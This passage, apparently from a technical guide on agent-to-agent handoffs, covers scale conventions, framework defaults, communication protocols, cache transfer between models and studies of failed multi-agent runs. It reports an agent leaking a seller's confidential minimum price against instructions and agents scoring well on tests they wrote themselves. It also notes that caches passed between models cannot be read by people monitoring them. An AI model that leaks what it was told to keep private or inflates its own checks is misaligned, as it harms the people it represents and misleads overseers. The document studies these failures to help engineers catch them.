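The meaning of "priority 1" depends on this client's convention, which A knows only from its settings. The developer could also add the ticket guide to B's system prompt, but the next agent in the chain might lack it. It is safer for A to write "priority 1 on a scale where 5 is most urgent", so that any agent that receives the number also receives its meaning.

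Converting a value to the receiver's convention is riskier than passing on the original value with its scale. Sender A could use $p' = 6 - p$ to turn priority 1 into priority 5 for receiver B, which counts the other way. If B's system prompt also tells it to reverse this client's priorities, B turns the 5 back into a 1 and misreads the priority. Passing on the original value with its scale avoids this because B can see whether anyone has converted it.

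Business software has its own conventions. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe an agent that recorded three units as done in Odoo, a program for managing stock and production. Odoo subtracts finished units that someone has already picked from the quantity in production, so it calculated that nothing remained to be made and cancelled the order, leaving the stock at zero. The agent noticed this, reported it accurately and asked before trying a repair. If it had reported only that the three units were "done", the next agent would have had good reason to think they were in stock.

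Status words can mislead in the same way. A sales agent in the study marked a decision as pending because several departments "did not issue records". The marketing agent was among them, but the sales agent had never contacted it. Anyone who takes "pending" to mean an unanswered request would wait for a reply that nobody had asked for.

A negotiation in the same study shows how agents can prevent such mistakes. Before filing a contract, the buyer's agent restated the terms to the seller's agent. It gave the start and end dates of the 12 months, the version of the price list the 12% discount applied to, and the usage the discount covered. It also asked the seller to report any difference before filing. Both agents ran Claude, and the two filed copies matched.

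### What frameworks pass by default

Developers often build agents with a framework, a software kit that handles the handoff. Frameworks differ in what they give the receiver by default.

| Framework and kind of handoff | What the receiver gets | What it doesn't get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, handoff | The entire conversation history, including tool calls | Only what the developer filters out |
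| Microsoft Agent Framework, handoff | All messages from the user and the agents | Tool calls and their results |
| Google Agent Development Kit, transfer of control | The full contents of the sender's working context, partly rewritten | Nothing from that context by default; all earlier history if the developer switches history off |
| Google Agent Development Kit, agent used as a tool | A specific prompt and the files it needs | The conversation history |
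| Claude Agent SDK, ordinary subagent | The prompt that the main agent writes, plus the subagent's own instructions | The main agent's conversation and tool results |

Microsoft's *Ensure handoff reliability and context preservation* says that the framework synchronises the full conversation history. The company's more precise reference page says that other agents do not receive tool-related content. In the migration, if A queries the database, gets matching counts for three months and then writes "the counts look fine", B receives that sentence but not the counts. If B will need a tool result, A has to repeat it in an ordinary message.

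Google's framework rewrites the conversation history because language models recognise only a few roles, such as user and assistant. Lin (2025), in *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production*, explains that a new agent that receives another agent's messages under "assistant" will treat those actions as its own. The framework therefore presents the messages as background and labels each with the agent that wrote it. Even a receiver running the same model as the sender needs these labels, since its permissions and tools may differ from the sender's.

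Switching history off may not remove as much as a developer expects. In a Google forum post, *Is there a configuration to prevent ADK from sending previous agent output*, a user reported that the previous agent's output still reached the next agent. This is one user's experience, but developers can easily check for the problem by reading the text the model receives.

Defaults can also change with an update. In version 0.6.0 of its Agents SDK, OpenAI began collapsing the history into a single message at each handoff. The company thought this worked better but advised developers to test it before upgrading. Version 0.7.0 turned the feature off by default. A developer who installed both updates would have twice changed what every receiver saw, without editing any agents.

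### Why passing everything is not enough

The complete history would still leave out most of these differences, because system prompts, tool lists and permissions are usually outside the conversation. Google's *IncludeContents* explains that the framework's history setting leaves the receiving agent's instructions and tools unchanged. A developer could add A's system prompt to the handoff, but B might then follow instructions meant for A, such as one that relies on A's harness to ask before a deletion.

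Longer histories also use more tokens. If each of five agents adds 20,000 tokens and passes on everything, the fifth starts with 80,000 tokens of other agents' work. The four receivers start with a combined 200,000 tokens of earlier work, and a harness normally resends an agent's context to the model at every step.

Lin warns that irrelevant logs and outdated tool results can make a model fixate on past patterns instead of following its current instructions. Lin gives no measurements, but Ganz and colleagues' coding escalations are consistent with this warning.

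Privacy is the strongest reason to limit what agents share when they work for different people. In a lease negotiation described by Shekkizhar and colleagues, the seller's agent confirmed a filing by pasting its internal analysis into a message to the buyer's agent. The analysis included the lowest price the seller would accept, \$350,000, which the agent had been instructed not to reveal. The filed contract still passed every check. In another case, an agent needed to tell a colleague only what a customer had consented to, but it also sent the customer's private record key.

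### What each side should declare

A short declaration of settings can replace much of this material. Microsoft's *Design agent handoff message schemas* recommends that the sender's instructions describe the content it passes on and the receiver's instructions describe the format it expects. The same approach can cover the settings that affect how the receiver understands and carries out the work. The details in the last column are invented.

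| Setting | What to declare | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Role | What each agent is responsible for and what it may not decide | B finishes the migration. Only finance may approve the deletion. |
| Tools | What the receiver can do, confirmed by a trial call | B can query both tables but can't open the ticket system's help pages. |
| Permissions | Which actions need approval, and whether software enforces this | A's harness asked before deletions. B's does not. |
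| Materials | Which documents each agent can open | B has request.md and agent_a.log but not the ticket guide. |
| Context | How much the receiver can read, and whether anyone has shortened the record | The log is complete but too long for B to read at once. |
| Model and sampling | Model version, reasoning effort and temperature | Both agents run the same model, B with lower effort. |
| Reasoning | Whether the record includes the sender's reasons | It doesn't, so A's note explains the order of the tables. |
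| Framework | What the handoff includes and leaves out | Tool results are missing from the conversation but are in the log. |
| Conventions | Scales, units, time zones and the meaning of status words | Priority 5 is most urgent. "Copied" does not mean "counted". |

Developers can write most of these entries once for each pair of agents, and the harness can fill in the model version and the tool list. The trial call is worth the small extra effort because an agent can be wrong about its own tools, like the Cursor agent that believed it had no internet access. When the other agent belongs to a different organisation, the sender should declare what it may agree to without revealing its private limits. For example, a seller's agent can state that it has authority to sign a lease but not disclose the lowest price it may accept.

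## Choosing a message format, a protocol or a channel other than text

If Agent B belongs to another company, Agent A needs an agreed way to find it, send it work and receive the result. A communication protocol is a set of rules for this, covering the structure and order of messages. Researchers have separately developed methods for one model to pass its internal state to another without text. Neither approach guarantees that the receiver will understand the work as the sender did.

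### What A2A and MCP carry

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other, while Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP as a client-server system. An application such as a code editor contains an MCP client, which connects to MCP servers that offer tools, data or ready-made prompts. In the migration, B could run the row count through one MCP server and open the client's ticket guide through another.

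Suppose that B runs as a separate service and A delegates the two open tickets to it over A2A:

1. B's operator publishes an Agent Card, a structured file that describes B and what it can do. A may find the card at a standard address on the operator's website, look it up in a registry or receive it privately.
2. A sends B a message made of parts. Each part holds text, a file or structured data.
3. B opens a task and gives the conversation an identifier, the contextId. A repeats the contextId in later messages, and each new turn gets its own task.
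4. B works on the tickets and can send updates on the way.
5. B returns the task as completed, with the product attached as an artifact, such as a file or a set of data.

This is a shortened follow-up message from A, with invented details:

```json
{
  "messageId": "msg-002",
  "contextId": "ctx-billing",
  "parts": [
    { "text": "Fix these tickets in order of priority." },
    {
      "data": [
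        { "ticket": 207, "priority": 5 },
        { "ticket": 212, "priority": 1 }
      ],
      "metadata": { "type": "TicketList", "schemaVersion": "1.0" }
    }
  ]
}
```

### A valid message with two meanings

B's software can check that every priority is a whole number from 1 to 5, and this message passes that check. B can still fix the two tickets in the wrong order and return a completed task. The result is also in the right format, so neither side reports an error.

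A schema defines a set $V$ of acceptable messages, and software can test whether a message $x$ belongs to it. Shared understanding requires something else,

$$m_A(x)=m_B(x)$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the meanings that the two agents give to the message. Reading the priority scale backwards still gives a number between 1 and 5, so no check on the range can catch the mistake. A field named "urgency" with values from "lowest" to "highest" would be much harder to misread.

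The metadata in the message follows a pattern that Microsoft recommends. The receiver's software uses the type to determine how to read the part, and the version number lets teams update their agents at different times. A new major version number signals an incompatible change. But if the client reversed its priority scale, the fields would look the same, and B would get a warning only if a developer remembered to raise the version number.

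A message that conforms to the protocol can also lack essential information. In Microsoft's sample, a user shopping for a laptop asks for more about option 4. The message includes a conversation summary and a list of the laptops found, but the list has only two entries and the summary doesn't name any laptops. The data are placeholders, so this isn't a real failure, but a real summary could easily leave the same gap.

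### Keeping track of the conversation

Sander and colleagues compared nine open-source protocols. All seven that connect agents with one another can carry text and structured data, and they support session state, so they can tie several messages to one piece of work. The other two, MCP and agents.json (a format that describes websites' interfaces to agents), carry only structured data and have no session state in their core design.

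With session state, both agents can use the contextId to match a message to its conversation, but they may not have the same record of that conversation. B may have stored the earlier messages under that ID, or it may have only what A resends.

Microsoft's engineers preferred to resend the context with each message. If each agent kept its own memory, the agents' versions of the conversation could drift apart, and a shared store would give every agent access to the coordinator's database. When the message contains all the context, an engineer can investigate a wrong answer by reading that message alone, and the coordinator can leave out anything private. Adding memory to an agent later is also easier than removing it. The engineers still recommend a shared store for trusted agents that already have access to it, especially if the conversations are too long to summarise. They base their advice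 on design arguments and report no measurements of how accurately agents worked under each arrangement.

### Agreeing on the meaning of messages

Most protocols require developers to choose the format beforehand, but Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) let the agents negotiate it while they run. In Agora, two agents begin in ordinary language and can write a Protocol Document, a plain-text description of everything an agent needs to know to take part. They can then exchange short structured messages.

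A and B can negotiate which end of the priority scale is urgent. They may still miss the problem because each thinks the answer is obvious, or they may interpret the document differently. Negotiation also uses tokens. If it takes 3,000 tokens and saves 150 on each later message, the savings equal the tokens spent after 20 messages. That could suit two agents that exchange tickets every day, but it would rarely be worthwhile for a single handoff.

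Sander and colleagues apply a principle from Agora's designers, that no protocol can be the most versatile, the most efficient and the easiest to adopt all at once. MCP's fixed formats favour efficiency and easy adoption, Agora and ANP favour versatility, and A2A lies in between. The researchers therefore expect several protocols to coexist. They selected the nine protocols using data from July 2025, so newer protocols and later changes may be missing. They found that all nine largely lacked privacy safeguards and ways to enforce policies. Using A2A wouldn't by itself stop B from dropping the invoices table.

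Researchers tried to standardize the meaning of agents' messages long before language models. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), from the early 1990s, labels each message with what the sender is doing, such as asking or telling. Its successor, the FIPA Agent Communication Language (ACL), has labels for acts such as requests and proposals, and fields for the sender, the receiver and the content. A message can also name an ontology, a vocabulary that defines the terms in the content. An ontology for this client could define the priority scale.

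ACL defines its labels in terms of mental states. Roughly, an agent may "inform" another of a claim only if it believes the claim and wants the other to believe it too. Critics mainly objected that agents could not verify one another's mental states. If A labels "row count confirmed complete" as "inform", B can't check whether A believes it, and the label doesn't show that A counted only three months. With language models, it also isn't clear what would count as a belief.

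A rule about public evidence is easier to check. For example, the rule could let A mark a count as verified only if A attaches the query and the result, so that B can rerun the query. The labels are still useful because they separate an order from a suggestion and a claim from a question, distinctions that ordinary summaries often blur.

### Why models cannot read each other's internal states

Some researchers would rather avoid the wording problem by not using words at all. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, consider fixed templates too rigid for open-ended work and ordinary language too ambiguous. They use the key-value cache, which a model builds as it reads. Each layer of the model computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, and stores them so that the model doesn't have to process the text again for every word it writes. When the model writes, a layer combines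 the stored values:

$$\text{output}=\sum_i w_i v_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}$$

Here $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$, $q$ is a vector for the word in progress, and $d$ is the length of the keys. The keys determine how much attention each earlier token gets, and the values determine what it contributes.

A second copy of the same model can use this cache unchanged, but another model may have a different number of layers, and its vectors may differ in length and meaning. Fu and colleagues plotted the caches of two Qwen models of different sizes. The caches lay far apart until a small neural network converted one into the form of the other.

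Different tokenizers can also split the same text differently, so the entries in two models' caches don't line up. Yun, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs*, give the example "The unbelievable result." Qwen3 splits it into four tokens and keeps "unbelievable" whole, while Ministral 3 splits that word into three and so uses six tokens. The third entry in Qwen's cache therefore stands for "result" and the third in Ministral's for a fragment of "unbelievable". The misalignment grows as the text gets longer. When the researchers passed a cache from Ministral to Llama and paired the tokens by token number instead of by their place in the text, Llama's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 63% to 7%.

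### How a translator works

A translator is a program that turns the sender's cache into one that the receiver can use. Developers train it once for each pair of sender and receiver, without changing either model. *Swarm Telepathy* (Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues, 2026) describes SwaT, a translator with about 300 million parameters. SwaT splits the text into the receiver's tokens and uses character positions to find the matching entries in the sender's cache. It also divides the layers of both models into seven to nine groups and matches the groups in order. From the matched entries, it predicts the keys and values that the receiver would have computed by reading the text.

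Training has two stages. In the first, the translator learns to make its output resemble the receiver's real cache. In the second, it learns to minimise

$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log p_R\left(y_t\mid \hat C,\,q,\,y_{<t}\right)$$

where $\hat C$ is the translated cache, $q$ the question, $y$ the desired answer and $p_R$ the probability that the receiver gives to each next token. The loss falls as the receiver becomes more likely to write that answer.

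The second stage matters because a cache can have nearly the right numbers and still distort the receiver's attention. Yun and colleagues found that one earlier method produced a cache closer to the receiver's real one than their own method did, but distorted the receiver's attention more. This is also a reason to doubt Zhou and colleagues' measure of what text loses, because that measure relies on the distance between internal states.

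### Accuracy and speed

Fu and colleagues' method, Cache-to-Cache, has both models read the same question and then merges their caches. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) presents XKV, for cases where the sender has text that the receiver lacks. With SwaT and with Yun and colleagues' HeteroFold, the receiver doesn't have to read any of the sender's text. All four methods have worked with models from different families.

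| Method | Pairs tested | Compared with | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache | Llama or Gemma to Qwen, and pairs of Qwen models | An analysis written by the sender | 3 to 5 points higher on average | 1.5 to 14 times faster |
| XKV | Six pairs of different models, three of copies | Messages in text | Higher on four of five datasets | 6.8 times faster |
| SwaT | Three cross-family pairs for this comparison, ten in all | A summary with a similar number of tokens | 15 to 19 points higher | 2.6 to 6.8 times less computing time for the sender |
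| HeteroFold | Six directions between Llama, Qwen and Ministral | The full text | Lower in 47 of 54 comparisons | Up to 10.7 times faster than reading the text |

In these tests, the result depends more on what a translated cache is compared with than on the translation method. The cache can outperform a short summary, but the full text usually preserves more. SwaT was tested against a summary that the sender wrote without knowing the question, so the summary often left out the answer. When Qwen passed a document to Llama, longer summaries cut SwaT's lead from 19 points to 11. HeteroFold was tested against the full text and usually scored lower. On questions about long conversations, Llama scored 52.3 when it read the text, 29.7 when it received Qwen's translated cache, and 43.2 with a cache from Ministral, a larger model.

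SwaT's receivers scored nearly as well as they do when reading the text themselves, and some scored higher. In one pair, a large receiver working from a small model's cache reached 160% of the score it got from reading the text, on a set of long documents. The translator trained partly on questions from the same benchmarks, so it probably learned what kind of answer earns a high score. The small model is unlikely to have understood the documents so much better than the large one.

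The best evidence that a cache holds more than its text comes from another test of SwaT, which used images. A Gemma model that can see images wrote a short caption for each one, and a text-only model then answered questions about the image. IBM's Granite model answered 21% of the questions correctly from the caption alone and 42% from the translated cache of the same caption, which Gemma had computed with the image in its context. A more careful note might have narrowed the gap, since the captions were short. Alabdulkareem and colleagues also say that the method did less well when a question depended on fine detail.

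### Checking that the information arrived

A higher score doesn't prove that the sender's knowledge reached the receiver. When Fu and colleagues paired a small Qwen model with a copy of itself, which had no extra knowledge to send, the model's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 37% to 46%. With a different model as the sender, it rose to 48%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on a different model's knowledge.

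*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tests whether information really passes from sender to receiver by giving the receiver a cache from another example. The sender sees four invented pairs of letter strings. The receiver, which doesn't see the pairs, is given one string and must choose the string paired with it from four options. If information gets through, only the right cache should help.

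| Method and models | Right cache | Cache from another example | Pairs given as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, copies of Qwen3-8B | 100% | 11% | 100% |
| KVComm, Qwen3-8B | 32% | 23% | 100% |
| Cache-to-Cache, Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 23% | 23% | 100% |

LatentMAS passes the whole cache between copies of one model, and all the information gets through. KVComm passes 11 of the 36 layers, and a little of the information gets through. With Cache-to-Cache's published translator, the test detected no transfer. Fu and colleagues designed Cache-to-Cache for models that read the same input, so the test was harder than its intended task. Cheng and colleagues don't claim that Cache-to-Cache's benchmark gains are false, but their result means that a developer shouldn't rely on it to pass on facts that only the sender has.

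On ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the tasks alone, even the contents of LatentMAS's cache hardly mattered. Qwen3-8B solved 93.7% of school mathematics problems with either the right cache or the wrong one. On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but swapping it for another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. A receiver can thus benefit from a cache for reasons unrelated to its subject.

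In a more realistic test of HeteroFold, each agent in a group of three or four from different model families held one private fact, and the group had to combine these facts to find the right answer. The agents were right 11.5% of the time before they communicated. After 15 rounds, they were right 30.6% of the time with caches and 29.2% with text. With only 65 tasks, this difference is too small to favor either channel, and accuracy was low with both.

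### What it costs to leave text behind

A translator works in one direction between two models, so connecting $n$ models to one another takes $n(n-1)$ translators, or 20 for five models. One SwaT translator takes less than a day to train on a single graphics processor, but replacing one of the five models would mean training eight new translators. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes CacheFuse, which needs no training and cuts the wait for the first word by a factor of up to 12.2 compared with text. It relies on families that release the same model in several sizes, so it doesn't solve the problem of connecting models from different developers.

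Developers also need access to the internals of both models. The experiments all use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet don't normally let customers take out its cache or put in another. This rules out the method for most handoffs that involve GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

Caches are very large. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values per token, and each of these is a vector of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes up

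$$2\times 32\times 8\times 128\times 2 = 131{,}072\ \text{bytes}$$

A token of text takes up a few bytes. In a small trial with four senders, *Federated Inference for Heterogeneous LLM Communication and Collaboration* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured 88 kilobytes per token for caches and 16 bytes for text. SwaT compared caches with summaries that had the same number of tokens, so the caches were thousands of times larger in bytes.

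The time needed to send a large cache can cancel the gain in speed. HeteroFold transferred the cache for 32,768 tokens in 0.5 seconds, while the receiver needed 5.2 seconds to read the same tokens as text, but the two graphics processors shared a very fast direct connection. At 131,072 bytes per token, that cache is 4.3 gigabytes and would take about 34 seconds to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, so text would probably be faster between two companies.

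People can't read a cache, which makes mistakes and leaks harder to find. In the tests with wrong caches, LatentMAS's receiver gave the other example's answer about 64% of the time, and a person couldn't have found the reason by inspecting the message. SwaT still needs the original text, which an operator can monitor, but the pictures show that a cache may contain information its text doesn't. A person can check a written note against the record, but could judge a cache only by questioning the receiver.

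Fu and colleagues suggest that caches could protect privacy because agents wouldn't exchange readable text, but this seems doubtful. When Yun and colleagues asked a receiver to restate a question it had received only as a cache, it could reproduce much of the wording. If A passes on the cache of its whole record, it also passes on the secrets in it, and nobody can remove them first.

### Writing each word together

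Models with different tokenizers can also cooperate without exchanging caches. In Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Dynamic Collaboration of Multi-Language Models based on Minimal Complete Semantic Units*, several models read the same question and choose each word of the answer together. One model may split "Llama" into "Lla" and "ma" and another into "Ll" and "ama", so their probabilities for the next token are not comparable. The researchers let each model continue until it has completed a word, and multiply the probabilities:

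$$P(\text{word})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(T_i\mid T_1,\dots,T_{i-1})$$

If the first model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 to the two fragments of "Llama", the word's probability is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the second model assigns 0.5 and 0.8, the word's probability is 0.40, and the average of the two models is 0.47. The software averages the models' probabilities this way, leaves out a model whose output differs greatly from the others', and picks the most likely word.

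Working together, three models of seven to nine billion parameters averaged 83.4% on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 82.1% for the best of them alone. On common-sense questions, the average rose from 76.7% to 79.8%. The output is ordinary text that anyone can read, but every model has to run for every word. All the models also need the same information from the start, so the method can't replace a handoff in which only the sender knows the facts. It can still combine two models' judgement on a difficult step.

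### Comparing the options

| Option | What it preserves | What it needs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Reasons, doubts and exceptions, if the sender writes them down | A receiver that can read the language | For most handoff notes, and for anything a fixed format didn't foresee |
| Typed messages | Exact values, their types and the conversation they belong to | A schema that both sides support and that defines its scales and terms | For regular exchanges, work between organisations and values that software will check |
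| Shared records | Everything in the log, including details the sender thought unimportant | Storage, access rights and a receiver that looks things up | For long, unfinished work among agents that may see the same material |
| Internal states | Much of what the sender's model computed from the text, sometimes including things it didn't write | Access to both models, a translator unless they are copies of one model, and a very fast connection | For frequent exchanges between fixed models on neighbouring machines, if a test with wrong caches shows that facts get through |

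These options work well together, and most handoffs need more than one. In the migration, A can explain the failed copy and its doubts about the row count in free text. It can send the tickets as typed data, with "highest" and "lowest" in place of 5 and 1, and give B access to the log and the ticket guide through MCP. A cache would add little here because the handoff happens once, B's model comes from another developer, and the finance department may want to read what A told B about its table.

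## Testing a handoff and tracing a failed one

If Agent B drops the wrong table, its operators need to know whether Agent A's note left something out or B misread it, because a better note won't fix a misreading. They also want to catch such faults before the pipeline goes live. Studies of failed runs show what tends to go wrong between agents, and some of their methods also work on a single pipeline.

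### What researchers found in failed runs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified failures in a way that later studies commonly use as a starting point. They labelled 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, where agents play roles such as programmer and tester. Their 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. Human annotators agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model that labelled runs automatically reached 0.77.

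Misalignment between agents made up 32.3% of the failures, and 36.9% in a set of 210 runs. This category covers much more than lost context. Its largest part, 13.2% of all failures, was cases where an agent's actions didn't match its own stated reasoning. Withheld information, the closest match to an omission at a handoff, made up less than 1%.

In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) searched these runs for cases where one agent failed to account for what another agent knew or intended. Of 423 runs labelled as misaligned, they excluded 258 because the other "agent" was only a program that executed code for a mathematics solver. They then examined 242 runs from the remaining frameworks, including some outside the original 423, and found 39 clear cases. In one, a coding agent wrote the hour of a scheduled job as hours and minutes, although the scheduler accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23.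 The testing agent tested the schedule without checking the format.

A case counted as clear only if the log showed what the agent should have done instead, so some of the other 203 runs may also contain misunderstandings. But quoting the 32.3% as the share of failures caused by agents misreading each other overstates what Cemri and colleagues measured.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Of 3,211 failed debates, 94.9% contained a failure to recover, such as ignoring a correction, and 83.4% contained a faulty group decision, such as agreeing too early. A debate can contain more than one kind of failure. Failed debates among copies of one model had fewer communication failures but more failures to recover than those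 among mixed models, perhaps because identical agents share blind spots.

In their study, a model that annotated debates without knowing the outcome found at least one error in 91.2% of the 500 that ended with the right answer. Faulty reasoning appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, whereas a wrong framing that persisted through the debate appeared in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. An error in the log of a failed run therefore may not have caused the failure, so it helps to compare the log with those of similar runs that succeeded.

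Debates only loosely resemble handoffs, since every agent in a debate has the question from the start. Pitre and colleagues also say they did not cover software agents or long jobs in which agents work through files and stored memory.

### Following a marked string

Labelling a finished run depends on judgement. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) uses a more mechanical method for part of its 900 tasks. The first agent receives a tracer, a unique string such as DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5 that has to reach the last agent unchanged. Software then searches each agent's output for the string to find exactly where it disappeared.

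The table shows the share of handoffs in which a tracer present in one agent's output was missing from the next agent's. Each agent in a straight chain has one predecessor, while at least one agent in a merging network combines the output of several.

| Model | Straight chain | Merging network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 mini | 16% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 8% | 27% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 3% | 16% |
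| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 65% |

Small losses add up over a chain of handoffs. If each handoff independently drops the tracer with probability $d$, the tracer survives $n$ handoffs with probability $(1-d)^n$. After three handoffs, that probability is 59% when $d$ is 16% and 91% when $d$ is 3%.

The tracer failed to reach the end of a merging network in 90 runs. In 47, the agent that combined the branches received the tracer in at least one message but left it out. In 22, none of the messages it received contained the tracer, nearly always because the first agent had never written it down. In the other 21, a later agent dropped it. One lost tracer stood for a rule to keep raw data for 97 days and disguise personal details. The combining agent wrote a sensible plan for the data pipeline that mentioned neither requirement.

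Each task was designed for a particular network, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap between the columns. The four models are also small or old by late-2026 standards. The method is easy to copy, however. A developer could attach a code such as RULE-FIN-07 to the finance department's condition and search every later note for it. The search would catch an omission, but the code could remain even if the rule next to it had been weakened. Finding it also wouldn't show how the receiver understood the rule, so "priority 1" in the migration would have passed any tracer test.

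### Why these shares are not failure rates

How often misalignment spoils a run depends on both its share of failures and the system's failure rate. If misalignment causes 32% of failures and each failed run has one cause, it spoils 1.6% of runs in a system that fails 5% of the time and 16% in one that fails half the time. A cause's share of failures can rise even as the system improves. In the debates run by Pitre and colleagues, giving agents a search tool cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, but the proportion of faulty group decisions was larger among the debates that still failed.

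The researchers also chose the tasks and often made them hard on purpose. Mazumder and colleagues planted false statements and had other agents press the target to break a rule. A company whose agents mostly issue routine refunds has a different mix of tasks and probably uses newer models.

How the agents are connected affects which failures can occur. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that several failures in Cemri and colleagues' list, including lost conversation history and repeated steps, can occur only when agents share one process, so they don't apply when each agent keeps its own context. Operators can therefore use the published categories as a checklist, but they have to measure their own failure rates.

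### Finding the step that lost a detail

Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) determine which step caused a missing detail by checking each step where it could have been lost. Their benchmark, *AppSci-Bench*, tests how well models build AI agents for businesses. An orchestrating agent interviews a simulated client, then delegates the coding to a subagent that sees only the written instructions and the workspace files.

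The finished program has to read attached documents from a field named file_data. The orchestrator's system prompt included this name, but in one build the orchestrator told the subagent about attached files and left the name out. The subagent guessed and wrote code that looked for fields called "content", "data" or "b64", so the program never read the contract it was supposed to review. That build scored 0.37 out of 1, while another build whose instructions mentioned "file data" scored 0.50.

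Srivastava and colleagues searched 292 builds by seven models for failures of this kind, covering both the attachment field and the fields required in the program's replies. They sorted the failures by three questions, which work for any log:

1. Did the sender ever have the detail? If not, it failed to obtain it. This explained 19 failures, all of them involving reply fields that the orchestrator had never got from the client.
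2. Did the detail reach the receiver in any instruction? If not, the sender failed to pass it on. This happened in 29 builds, or 9.9%, and always concerned the attachment field.
3. If the receiver had the detail, did it act on it correctly? In six cases it didn't.

The 9.9% is a lower bound on the share of builds that lost something at the handoff, because the search covered only exact field names. The orchestrator may also have left out business rules or the client's answers. When a name arrived after the subagent had written the code, the search counted the error as the subagent's.

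The rate of loss varied widely by task and model. The field name was lost in 24 of the 42 builds that reviewed documents for compliance, where the task description had no section on the program's interface, and in none of the 166 builds in four other tasks. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the name in the 18 builds each that needed it, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost it in four each and GPT-OSS-120B in eight. Compliance builds that lost the name averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the others, but some of that gap is probably because weaker models lost the name more often.

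Three of the models also ran in their developers' own coding harnesses, where the same agent read the specification and wrote the code. None of the 54 builds from those runs failed to read attachments. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the subagent the specification as a file, so the orchestrator no longer has to retype it.

Searching for exact words can lead to blaming the wrong agent when a detail needs explanation. A's original note included the words "priority 1" but left out whether 1 was the highest or lowest priority, which A knew and B needed. Someone who searched for "priority 1" would find it in the note and wrongly conclude that A passed the priority on and B mishandled it. Whoever traces the error should first write down the fact that would have changed B's action, then search for that fact in any wording.

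### Replaying old handoffs

Tracing explains only one failure, so to test whether a new receiver does worse overall, a developer can replay stored handoffs through it, using the kind of pairing Khraishi and colleagues used for single turns.

1. Pick a sample of past handoffs and restore the files, databases and messages to their state at that moment. Use copies without access to live systems, so that no replay can pay an invoice or delete a table. The copy must also hide later events, such as an approval that finance gave the next day.
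2. Let the sender's model continue from its full record. This is the baseline for the handoff loss.
3. Let the new receiver continue from whatever the real handoff would give it.
4. Score both results with the same checks, and don't tell the person or model that scores them which is which.

Suppose a developer does this for 200 episodes and gets the following results. The numbers are invented.

| | Succeeds with the switch | Fails with the switch |
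|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds without the switch** | 138 | 22 |
| **Fails without the switch** | 10 | 30 |

Success falls from 160 episodes to 148, or from 80% to 74%. Only the episodes where the two runs differ affect the change. If $b$ episodes succeed only without the switch and $c$ only with it, the change and its standard error are

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{c-b}{n}\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

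With $b=22$, $c=10$ and $n=200$, the change is −6 points, with a standard error of 2.8 points. The 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from about −11.5 to −0.5 points. The switch probably does some harm, but the data fit a trivial loss almost as well as a serious one. An exact test is also borderline, since a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 would occur about 5% of the time if the switch made no difference.

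Pairing makes the test more precise. If the same success rates came from two separate sets of 200 episodes, the interval would run from about −14 to +2. Halving the width of the paired interval would take about 800 episodes. If many episodes come from one client or codebase, they provide less information than the same number of independent episodes, so the calculation should treat each client or codebase as a unit.

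Some of the 32 differences would occur without any switch, because a model's results vary from run to run. A developer can check this by running the baseline twice. If the sender's two runs differ in 25 episodes, for example, a single failure after the switch is weak evidence of a handoff problem, and rewriting the note because of it would be a mistake.

The choice of episodes can also hide a loss. In the coding handoffs of KC and Budathoki, receivers given only the files solved 34% to 46% of tasks overall, but only 14% to 24% in the 110 handoffs where the sender had left real work to do. A sample full of nearly finished jobs will make every receiver look good. The test sample should include interrupted repairs, actions that need approval, and clients with unusual conventions.

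The agents under test shouldn't write the checks. In AppSci-Bench, 86 of 132 builds scored nearly perfectly on tests written by the same model that built them. When Claude Opus 4.8 used its own tests to improve its programs, its scores rose by an average of 16.9 points on those tests but only 3.2 points on the benchmark's hidden tests.

### A poor note or a misreading

The replay measures the whole handoff loss. To distinguish a poor note from a misreading, a developer can give the job to both the real receiver and a fresh copy of the sender, which has the same model and settings but not the record. Each works from the sender's actual note and, separately, from a perfect note that states everything the job requires. The success rates below are also invented.

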